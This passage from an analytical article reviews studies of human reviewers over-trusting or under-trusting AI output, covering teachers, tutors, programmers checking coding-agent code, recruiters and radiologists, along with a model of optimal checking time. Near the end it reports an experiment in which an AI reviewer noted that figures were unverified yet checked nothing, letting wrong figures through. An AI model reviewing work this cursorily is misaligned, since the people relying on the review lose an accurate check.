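Monash University, one of the researchers' institutions, gave its press statement a misleading title, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. When asked directly, teachers were against letting AI grade, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5, but they still deferred to its harsh marks. Employers can't assume that staff who complain about an AI check its work closely.

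The statement also describes younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The label's estimated effect was larger for teachers under 51 (0.463 points) and for those with a postgraduate degree (0.442). But Goulas and colleagues warn that some subgroup estimates overlap and that readers should interpret the differences cautiously. The differences are therefore weak evidence for choosing reviewers by age.

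### An easy check with little at stake

Teachers only had to count the right answers to check a mark, so a lack of expertise can't explain the errors they left uncorrected, though it could explain some of the physicians' misses. This makes the experiment a good test of deference, but a poor guide to what happens when the right answer is hard to find. The researchers note that ambiguity could make teachers rely on the AI more, or push them to form their own view.

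The teachers also had little reason to take care, because no real student would receive the mark and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, however accurate the marking. The median teacher finished all 21 questions in 7.2 minutes. Inattention probably inflated the gap under both labels, so some of what looks like anchoring may be indifference. Inattention is less likely to explain the difference between the labels, because the researchers assigned them at random.

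Each teacher completed only one exercise, so none had time to become complacent after a long run of good marks from the same system. Any effect of the AI label came from beliefs teachers already held. The effect could be larger or smaller in a school that had used an AI grader for a year.

The average gap also doesn't show the miss rate. An average of 1.384 could mean that 46% of teachers left the 5 unchanged and the rest gave the full 8, or that every teacher gave a mark between 6 and 7. A head teacher would want to know which, because in the first case some teachers didn't correct the error at all, while in the second they all saw something wrong but corrected too little.

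### Tutors who overrode correct advice

Every supplied mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all marks would have done well. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) mixed right and wrong advice, so it can also show the errors people make by distrusting correct advice. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The researchers first taught all participants that good praise is specific and credits effort instead of talent. Each participant judged 20 examples without AI and 80 with judgments from GPT-4, which appeared alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time.

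They conclude that experienced tutors often override correct suggestions. Averaging their results over the four versions with AI gives a fuller picture:

| | Tutors without AI | Tutors with AI | Lay people without AI | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

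Tutors rejected the AI's correct advice 18% of the time, compared with 11% for lay people. But when the AI was wrong, they still ended up with its answer in 70% of cases, 18 percentage points more than without AI. They resisted wrong advice only a little better than lay people did, so "sceptical" describes them poorly. In a typical set of 20 judgments, they made about three errors by rejecting the AI's 16 correct answers and about three by agreeing with its four wrong ones. These numbers were similar only because the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong.

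As with the dermatology questions, the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people working without it, and more than half of their answers were wrong. The AI's advice cut the tutors' error rate by 7 percentage points when it was right and raised it by 18 when it was wrong. If tutors reacted the same way to a better or worse AI, it would have to be right more than about 72% of the time to reduce their errors overall. Both groups would have scored higher, at 80%, if they had copied every AI answer.

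Written explanations made tutors follow the AI more. Tutors who saw the AI's reasoning as well as its verdict rejected fewer correct answers than those who saw only the verdict (15.6% vs. 20.6%), but accepted more wrong ones (75.0% vs. 66.0%). They took about ten seconds per judgment, compared with six for the verdict-only group. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

The tutors' expertise is open to doubt. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than lay people who had just completed the same short training. In a later summary, *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026), Chen suggests that experts overrode the AI because they relied on deep knowledge in cases where the model's pattern-matching was more accurate. But deep knowledge should have given the tutors some advantage over lay people when they worked without AI, and there is no sign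 of one, so their overrides may owe more to confidence than to knowledge.

Two other claims in the summary need correcting. It compares participants with an AI that was 88% accurate, but 88% was GPT-4's score on the wider collection of examples. The AI that participants saw was right 80% of the time. The summary also reports that lay people significantly outperformed tutors when AI was present, but the significance test it cites covered work with and without AI together. Chen and colleagues found no significant evidence that AI helped one group more than the other.

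The two education experiments are compatible, because the same person can accept a wrong mark in one case and reject a correct judgment in the next. The tasks also differed. The Greek teachers had a list that established the fair mark, while the tutors had to apply a standard on which even the two senior tutors who prepared the answer key sometimes disagreed. A tutor who overrode the "correct" answer may therefore occasionally have been right. All the advice in the tutoring experiment came from an AI, so we don't know whether the tutors would have overruled a colleague just as often.

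## Programmers accepting code with hidden defects from an AI agent

A programmer can test AI-written code by running it, which a physician can't do with a drafted reply. But running the code exposes a fault only if the programmer picks an input that triggers it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how often people expose faults this way when they work with a coding agent, an AI system that changes the files itself instead of only suggesting code.

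The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they prompted an agent and asked for fixes, caring only whether the end result worked. One checked the AI's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had skipped them.

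In the experiment that followed, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function and ran the supplied checks. They could also read and edit the code, try their own inputs and question the agent. They couldn't submit the function until it passed the checks, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent returned one correct function, one that passed the checks despite a silent defect, and one that failed them because of an obvious defect.

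### Activity and scrutiny

In the billing task, the function had to turn a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Suppose a programmer tries three inputs:

| Input | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
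| $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The programmer could run the first two tests a hundred times and learn nothing about refunds, although the second looks careful because it covers a rule in the brief. A check counts as scrutiny of a particular point only if its result would change if that point were wrong. Asking the agent to "check the code" doesn't count as scrutiny of refunds either, unless the agent happens to examine them and the programmer understands what it found.

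Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, a miss rate of 61%. They noticed about 32 (45%) but failed to repair four of those. They readily identified the obvious defects, but this hardly tested their vigilance, since a comment pointed out the problem and they needed a pass to continue.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
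| Class conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 min |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 min |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 min |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 min |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 min |
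| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 min |

The average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Excluding the billing task, participants fixed 19 of 59, or 32%. The hardest defect was a "less than or equal to" sign that should have been "less than", so a class that ended at ten merged with one that began at ten.

### Where participants lost the defects

Dissanayake and colleagues coded participants' messages and test inputs, combined them with the activity logs, and traced how far each person got with each silent defect:

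| Step | Cases that got this far | Cases lost since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | – |
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 | 6 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

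Participants did some extra checking in 92% of cases, so a manager looking only for signs of activity would have found little to worry about. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was doing nothing more specific than rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work. In another six cases, participants relied on the required checks alone. Together, these 29 rubber-stamps made up 41% of the 71 approvals. In five other cases, participants tested a sensible risk but the wrong one, which counts as a miss rather than a rubber-stamp.

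The five cases of misread evidence are perhaps the most surprising. These participants had output that exposed the defect, the equivalent of a $50 balance after a full refund, but didn't realise what it meant, so more tests would not have helped them much.

One participant noticed that the supplied example in the tags task never tested whether the code ignored capitalization, checked this, and saw the code fail. Another assumed the solution was correct because it passed the test cases and the required checks. A third copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. Asking an agent to write tests can work, but the programmer still has to know what the tests leave out.

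The boundaries between these steps are approximate. Two researchers agreed on 75% of the codes in a sample of the data. Silent reading also leaves little trace in a log, so a participant who studied the refund line and misjudged it could look as if they had barely checked.

### Confidence, time and eye movements

Participants were almost as confident when they left a defect in the code as when they fixed it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed or failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. The researchers then showed participants their results, but the gap in the second round was still small (4.22 vs. 3.94).

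Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful, because some people give higher ratings in general. Participants gave the ratings at the end of each task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

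Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers find more defects. Participants also spent more time on class conflicts than on billing, but fixed far fewer of the defects.

In the keyboard logs, participants spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. How fast they typed and how far they moved the cursor made no difference. Much of the useful work therefore seems to have happened while they weren't typing, probably in reading and thinking, and software that treated constant input as a sign of diligence would miss it.

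Participants' eye movements, recorded by smart glasses, didn't reliably show who was checking well. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point) per minute. But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once made more fixations per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish successes from failures either.

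### Experience and earlier failures

More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% and intermediate programmers 39%, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%. These figures are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less skilled participants were not correspondingly less confident, which is a problem because an agent lets them hand over code that they couldn't have written and may not understand.

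Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure restores scrutiny, which fades after a single success, though they call the evidence suggestive.

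This evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their attention had merely faded, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. That 9% is based on 11 cases from only six people, who may have been weaker reviewers. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but this wouldn't remove differences in ability.

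### How far the result applies to working programmers

The participants were 19 to 35 years old and needed only basic Python. They also weren't really accountable for the code, because nobody was going to use it. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. A programmer accountable for a billing system might well have caught more defects.

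On the other hand, the experiment may understate the share of defects that programmers miss at work. Half of the functions that passed the supplied checks at the first attempt were wrong, and defects are presumably far rarer in ordinary work. Participants also became suspicious. After seeing the first round's results, one thought the questions might contain a trap and checked more thoroughly.

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did some extra checking in about the same share of cases in both rounds (92% and 91%), but in the second they more often checked the right point and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The first-round miss rate of 72% is still probably the better guide to how these people would treat an agent they had no particular reason to doubt.

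Like Biro's experiment, this one had no comparison without AI, so it can't show how much of the failure was automation bias. A rate of 39% would not have been unusual for a single software inspector before AI, going by the figures in Panko's 2016 review. But one would hope for a better rate on a single short function, especially when the reviewer can run it.

### Other experiments with AI code

The closest comparison is Kaufman and Murali (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks that something is true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten AI-written assertions. About half the assertions were wrong. Participants accepted 51% of the wrong ones and rejected 26% of the correct ones. This gives a discrimination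 index (d′) of about 0.6, far below the 3.2 of the careful reviewer in the earlier worked example.

The averages hide large differences between functions. One function lists the elements that two lists share, without duplicates. The wrong assertion kept duplicates, so it would have rejected some correct answers, but only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed. For another function, which deals with matching parentheses, 82% rejected the wrong assertion and 82% also rejected the correct one. In both cases, the programmers could hardly tell right from wrong; they tended to accept both assertions for the first function and reject both for the second. These were extreme examples, each based on only a dozen or so judgments per assertion.

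Kaufman and Murali also found that programmers were highly confident whether or not they were right. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to catch one. The programmers had nothing to repair, so repair time can't explain the difference. Unlike in the agent experiment, programming experience did not predict accuracy.

A follow-up in which ten developers thought aloud suggests why people so often fail to produce a test that reveals a defect. The developers used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion wrong, and in 14 of those 18 they used it to confirm a suspicion they already had. If programmers usually work this way, they will rarely produce the test that would expose a defect in code they don't already suspect.

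Studies with larger or more professional samples mostly measure something other than missed bugs. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, three with planted bugs. A label saying that the code's author had used AI changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they left. Nearly all of the engineers used AI to write code themselves, which may explain why the label mattered less to them than it did to the Greek teachers. It is also unclear how many noticed the label.

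Some of the engineers left no comments even on the code with bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. This was reasonable for a study that counted comments, but as a workplace rule it would make every reviewer comment without ensuring that any of them checked the code carefully.

Reviewers may look longer at code labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the code with the AI label for longer, up to 60% longer for a complex passage, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length. The researchers interpret this as no increase in thoroughness, although many participants said they had reviewed that code more thoroughly.

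That interpretation may be too pessimistic. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, time distinguished a person's successful reviews from their failed ones, but the length of eye movements didn't. The label could have helped reviewers find more faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure how many the reviewers found.

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a cruder test of attention in a classroom experiment, reported in *To Tab or Not to Tab*. They inserted deliberately wrong one-line suggestions into a code-completion tool that 55 first-year programming students were using. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up might get a line that made it go down. Students who accepted more suggestions with the tab key also accepted more of the wrong ones. The correlation was strong (0.73), partly because accepting a wrong suggestion with the tab key counts towards both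 measures. Students who ran their code more often also tended to accept more of the wrong suggestions, so frequent testing was not a sign of careful reading.

Security flaws often stay hidden because insecure code usually works. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task, with a manipulated version of ChatGPT in three of the four conditions. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) summarise that experiment in *From Preventive to Reactive* and report that the developers frequently trusted insecure suggestions. They also observed professional engineers working with an AI assistant and found that none put security requirements in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerabilities in an interview.

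A study with an unaided condition suggests that this problem predates AI assistants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Copilot helped them produce working code, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution in either condition, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure.

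## Recruiters given more and less accurate AI advice

In a study of 181 professional recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) compared those who believed they had a good AI with those who believed they had a worse one. The experiments with physicians, teachers and programmers didn't make this comparison, so they don't show whether people check less as an AI gets better.

The recruiters, hired through a freelancing platform, screened applicants for a software engineering job. They charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter went through 44 applications one at a time, clicking buttons to reveal parts of the CV, and decided whom to interview. They were told to judge applicants only on how good they were at maths.

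Hiring decisions rarely have a known right answer, so Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that had measured each person's maths ability. A decision was correct if the recruiter chose someone above the required level or turned down someone below it.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The two imperfect AIs came from an earlier project in which about 400 software engineers tried to predict maths ability from the same data. The perfect AI gave the true answer. Recruiters read a description of their AI, including its accuracy, before they started.

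Each recruiter assessed four applications without AI and then eight under their assigned condition, and found out after each decision whether it was right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which recruiters assessed without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162.

### Why a better AI could lead to more mistakes

Dell'Acqua's prediction came from a simple model. An AI gives each applicant a score, s, between 0 and 1, and a higher score suggests a better applicant. The scores are noise when the AI's precision, a, is 1, and they become more reliable as a grows. The recruiter can go by the score or investigate and learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, and investigating subtracts C from the payoff, where C is less than a half.

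If half of all applicants are good, the chance that a particular applicant is good is

P(good) = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter investigates only when this chance is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter has too little doubt for investigating to be worthwhile.

For example, an applicant might have a score of 0.7 and take 0.2 in effort to investigate. If a = 2, the chance that the applicant is good is 70%, so the recruiter investigates and gets the decision right. With the better AI (a = 3), the chance is 84%, which is above the 80% limit, so the recruiter offers an interview without investigating and is wrong about 16% of the time. The better AI makes this decision less accurate, but the recruiter is still better off because skipping the investigation saves 0.20 in effort and loses about 0.16 in expected accuracy.

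Mistakes are therefore most common with an AI of middling quality, because a recruiter investigates every candidate when the AI is useless and has no errors to correct when it is perfect.

The model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. The assumption fits his recruiters poorly, because they were right only 72% of the time without AI. They would have been more accurate copying an AI that was right 85% of the time than ignoring it and investigating for themselves.

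### Time, effort and accuracy

The table adds the differences that Dell'Acqua estimated, after adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics, to the average for recruiters without AI:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53.1% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score including confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
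| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s | 18.8 s |
| Clicks per application | 8.06 | 8.72 | 8.23 | 8.12 |

The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those without any AI, and the 1.4-second gap is well within the margin of error. "Falling asleep at the wheel" is therefore a slightly misleading description, because the weaker AI slowed recruiters down while the better one left their pace about the same.

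The evidence on effort is weaker. Recruiters opened about the same number of sections whichever AI they had, and none of the differences in clicks is statistically significant. The extra ten seconds were presumably spent reading or thinking about the same information, which may well be useful. Among the programmers who checked an agent's code, those who found the defect also tended to spend more time not typing.

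Dell'Acqua's tables don't show how often recruiters followed wrong advice. But because every decision was a yes or a no, one can estimate it from how often the AI was right, how often recruiters followed its advice, and how often recruiters were right.

| | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice that recruiters followed (miss rate) | 5% | 48% | – |
| Right advice that recruiters rejected (false alarms) | 31% | 22% | 15% |

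The estimated jump from 5% to 48% is not good evidence that people stop catching errors when the AI improves, because the 5% is hard to believe. Recruiters would have had to be right on about 95% of the applications that the AI got wrong, although they were right on only 72% of all applications without AI. The instructions also described the AI's mistakes as close calls, and people in the dermatology and tutoring experiments found the cases that the AI got wrong harder than the rest. One of the published figures may therefore not measure what it appears to.

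The false alarms are more plausible. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overrode it in 15% of cases, each time mistakenly.

### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters, the 72% who agreed that they had considerable experience in recruitment.

| Correct decisions | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
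|---|---|---|---|---|
| More experienced recruiters | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |
| Less experienced recruiters | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |

The pattern makes sense because a recruiter with better judgment can add more to a weak AI's advice and has more to lose by second-guessing a perfect AI. But only 49 recruiters were less experienced, about 12 in each condition, and the gaps between the two imperfect AIs are about two percentage points in either direction. Recruiters also rated their own experience after the task, so a frustrating or flattering hour with the AI could have affected their answers.

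The paper's abstract also states that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved. The tables don't support this. These recruiters' accuracy rose from about 74% in the first 16 scored applications to 77% in the last 16, but accuracy rose at least as much among recruiters with the better AI and those with no AI.

### Collins's objections

The experiment became well known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage in which Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. The comparison with no AI is wrong, since recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI. Collins, who writes about behavioural science, makes three broader objections.

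Dell'Acqua points out that accuracy was almost the same with either imperfect AI. In his tables, the difference between 75.4% and 74.4% has a p-value of 0.52, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the two AIs had the same effect. His conclusion that the weaker AI led to better decisions relies on the score that includes confidence, where the p-value is 0.06 or 0.05 depending on the adjustments.

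That score gives a correct decision 6 to 10 points and a wrong one 1 to 5. An extremely confident recruiter gets 10 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. The recruiters with the weaker AI scored 0.21 points higher. A difference of one percentage point in correct decisions can account for at most 0.09 of this, even if every recruiter was extremely confident every time. The rest must come from recruiters being more confident in their correct decisions or less confident in their wrong ones. That has some value, but a recruiter's doubts don't help an applicant who is rejected anyway. Dell'Acqua states that he registered both measures in advance. Collins could not check this because the registration was under embargo.

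Collins also argues that the recruiters should not have been involved. Alone, the 85% AI would have been right about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it. It would also have been more accurate than the recruiters with the weaker AI or none, and about as accurate as those with the perfect AI, who were right 84.8% of the time. On this view, recruiters with the better AI were too alert and would have done best to approve everything unread.

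This is a fair criticism of using people for this task, but it applies less well to most AI drafts. The recruiters had to guess each person's test score from a few facts and could not check the answer, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation and a programmer can run the code. When a check can show whether the work is right, a reviewer who is worse than the AI at producing it may still catch the AI's mistakes.

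Collins also suspects that the percentages made no difference and that the words used to describe each AI may have influenced recruiters instead. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while those with the 75% AI read "well" and "some mistakes". The practice round could hardly have corrected a false impression, since in eight applications the better AI would make about one mistake and the weaker one about two.

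The tables can't show whether the AI's accuracy or the wording used to describe it made recruiters complacent, because the two always changed together. If accuracy was the cause, a company would have to choose between a good AI and attentive staff. If the wording was the cause, the company could keep the good AI and describe it less enthusiastically.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

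Experts also commonly reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to estimate the likelihood of particular abnormalities on patients' chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

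The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. They also took about 4% longer with the AI, so its accuracy did not lead them to rush.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the radiologists combined the AI's estimates with their own. Two mistakes best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

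The second mistake is double counting. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1, or 75%. The AI's evidence also favours disease by 3 to 1, but it comes only from the same shadow. It therefore adds nothing, and the radiologist should stay at 75%. Multiplying the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%, would be right only if the AI's evidence were independent.

Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to give a case to the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using AI. A hospital that needs someone to answer for every diagnosis can't leave cases to the AI alone, but it could still have the radiologist read some X-rays without seeing the AI's estimate.

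Radiologists can give an AI's advice too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly altered 30% of an AI's outputs by a plausible amount. When radiologists saw the AI's output before reaching their own decision, they followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they revised their first judgment towards the wrong answer in 61 of 180 (34%). To correct both tendencies, radiologists would have to trust the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong, which requires some way to tell the difference.

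### When less checking is rational

A reviewer who checks less because the AI has improved may be making a sensible decision. Lijo borrows a model from the theory of search, which the military developed to look for hidden targets, to work out how long a reviewer should check a draft. It uses four quantities:

- q is the share of drafts that contain an error, or the error prevalence
- κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there
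- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it
- c is the time an error costs later if it gets through, whoever has to deal with it

The longer a reviewer checks a draft, the less likely the draft is to still contain an undiscovered error. After V minutes, the probability is q × e^(−V/κ). If κ is five minutes, a reviewer misses 37% of errors after checking for five minutes and 14% after ten.

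One more minute finds an error with a probability of about 1/κ times that remaining chance, and each find saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is worth spending until the remaining chance of an error has fallen to

q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

The time it takes to get there is

V = κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If q is below q† to begin with, checking costs more than it saves.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 600 minutes, so an error that gets through costs ten hours. This makes q† equal to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. Applying the formulas to AIs of different quality gives:

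| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Miss rate | Drafts approved with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 3% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 2%, the share of approved drafts with an error doesn't change. The reviewer always stops checking when the remaining risk reaches 0.85%, so a better AI only lets them stop sooner. The company saves time, but its customers see no improvement until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

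The miss rate rises from 3% to 42% and then to 100%, even though this reviewer makes the best possible decision each time. So a rising miss rate does not by itself show that reviewers have become careless. In this example, the reviewer is right to rubber-stamp drafts from the 0.5% AI by approving them unread.

The same formulas can show when a high miss rate is indefensible. The physicians who approved AI-drafted patient messages missed about 67% of the errors, and 22% of the drafts had one. A reviewer who knew this and stopped checking at the best moment would miss 67% only if q† were about 15%. For each minute it took to find an error, missing it would then be worse than repairing it by the equivalent of less than seven minutes. That might be true of a misspelt drug name that the patient would understand, but not of an error involving a child with ketoacidosis.

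The constant rate of approved errors depends on the convenient assumptions that each draft has at most one important error, and that the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong and decides in advance how long to look. Lijo also calculated the rate for a reviewer who stops at the first error found. It is 0.60% with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time and 0.84% with one that is wrong 2% of the time, so slightly more errors get through with the better AI.

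Making errors easier to find has a different effect from making them rarer. If κ falls from five minutes to one, perhaps because each figure links to its source, q† falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. Fewer errors then get through at every AI error rate above 0.17%.

### The cost of trusting an AI too much

The reviewer in this model knows the AI's error rate, but real reviewers usually have to guess. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts and the reviewer believes it is wrong in 1%. The reviewer then checks for less than one minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of approved drafts contain an error instead of 0.85%. The reviewer's timesheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft, but with the extra errors counted, the total loss is 33.5 minutes.

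In general, if a reviewer believes that the AI is m times more reliable than it is, and still does some checking, the total loss is

κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

The formula also works for reviewers who trust the AI too little. A reviewer who believes the AI is wrong ten times more often than it is wastes only seven minutes per draft, because extra checking has diminishing returns but doesn't cause serious errors. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore lean towards distrust.

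An organisation would need to audit many drafts to work out whether an AI is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions in an experiment with AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs and could look up each of the nine figures in a brief. The prompt set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. The AI reviewer checked more when it had information that errors were common, but the increase was not gradual, as the model predicts it should be. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either all nine figures or none.

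When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the AI reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the figure was unverified but still checked nothing. Lijo states explicitly that these results are not direct evidence about people, who have no prompt listing the costs and may get tired or bored.

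*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about over-trust with a different model, in which a worker with limited time decides how much effort to put into each project. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases total successful work, because the worker can spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If the worker overrates the AI, a better AI can reduce the total.

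In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, accuracy can fall even when the recruiter knows exactly how good the AI is. The two models are compatible because Dell'Acqua measures the share of decisions that are correct, leaving out what the recruiter does with the time saved, while Qi and Wang measure the total amount of good work done.

All these calculations also change if the reviewer doesn't bear all the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an error wastes 600 minutes, but only 60 of them are the reviewer's. From the reviewer's point of view, q† is then 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, so even an AI that gets one draft in ten wrong isn't worth checking. An employer could try to make up the difference with pay, but a contract that rewards vigilance is harder to design when the AI is more reliable.

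### When errors become rare

People may also miss more errors simply because errors are rare. In visual search, where someone looks for a target such as a weapon in a baggage scan, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in a 2005 experiment, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

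The effect also appears in professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in the clinic than in the session.

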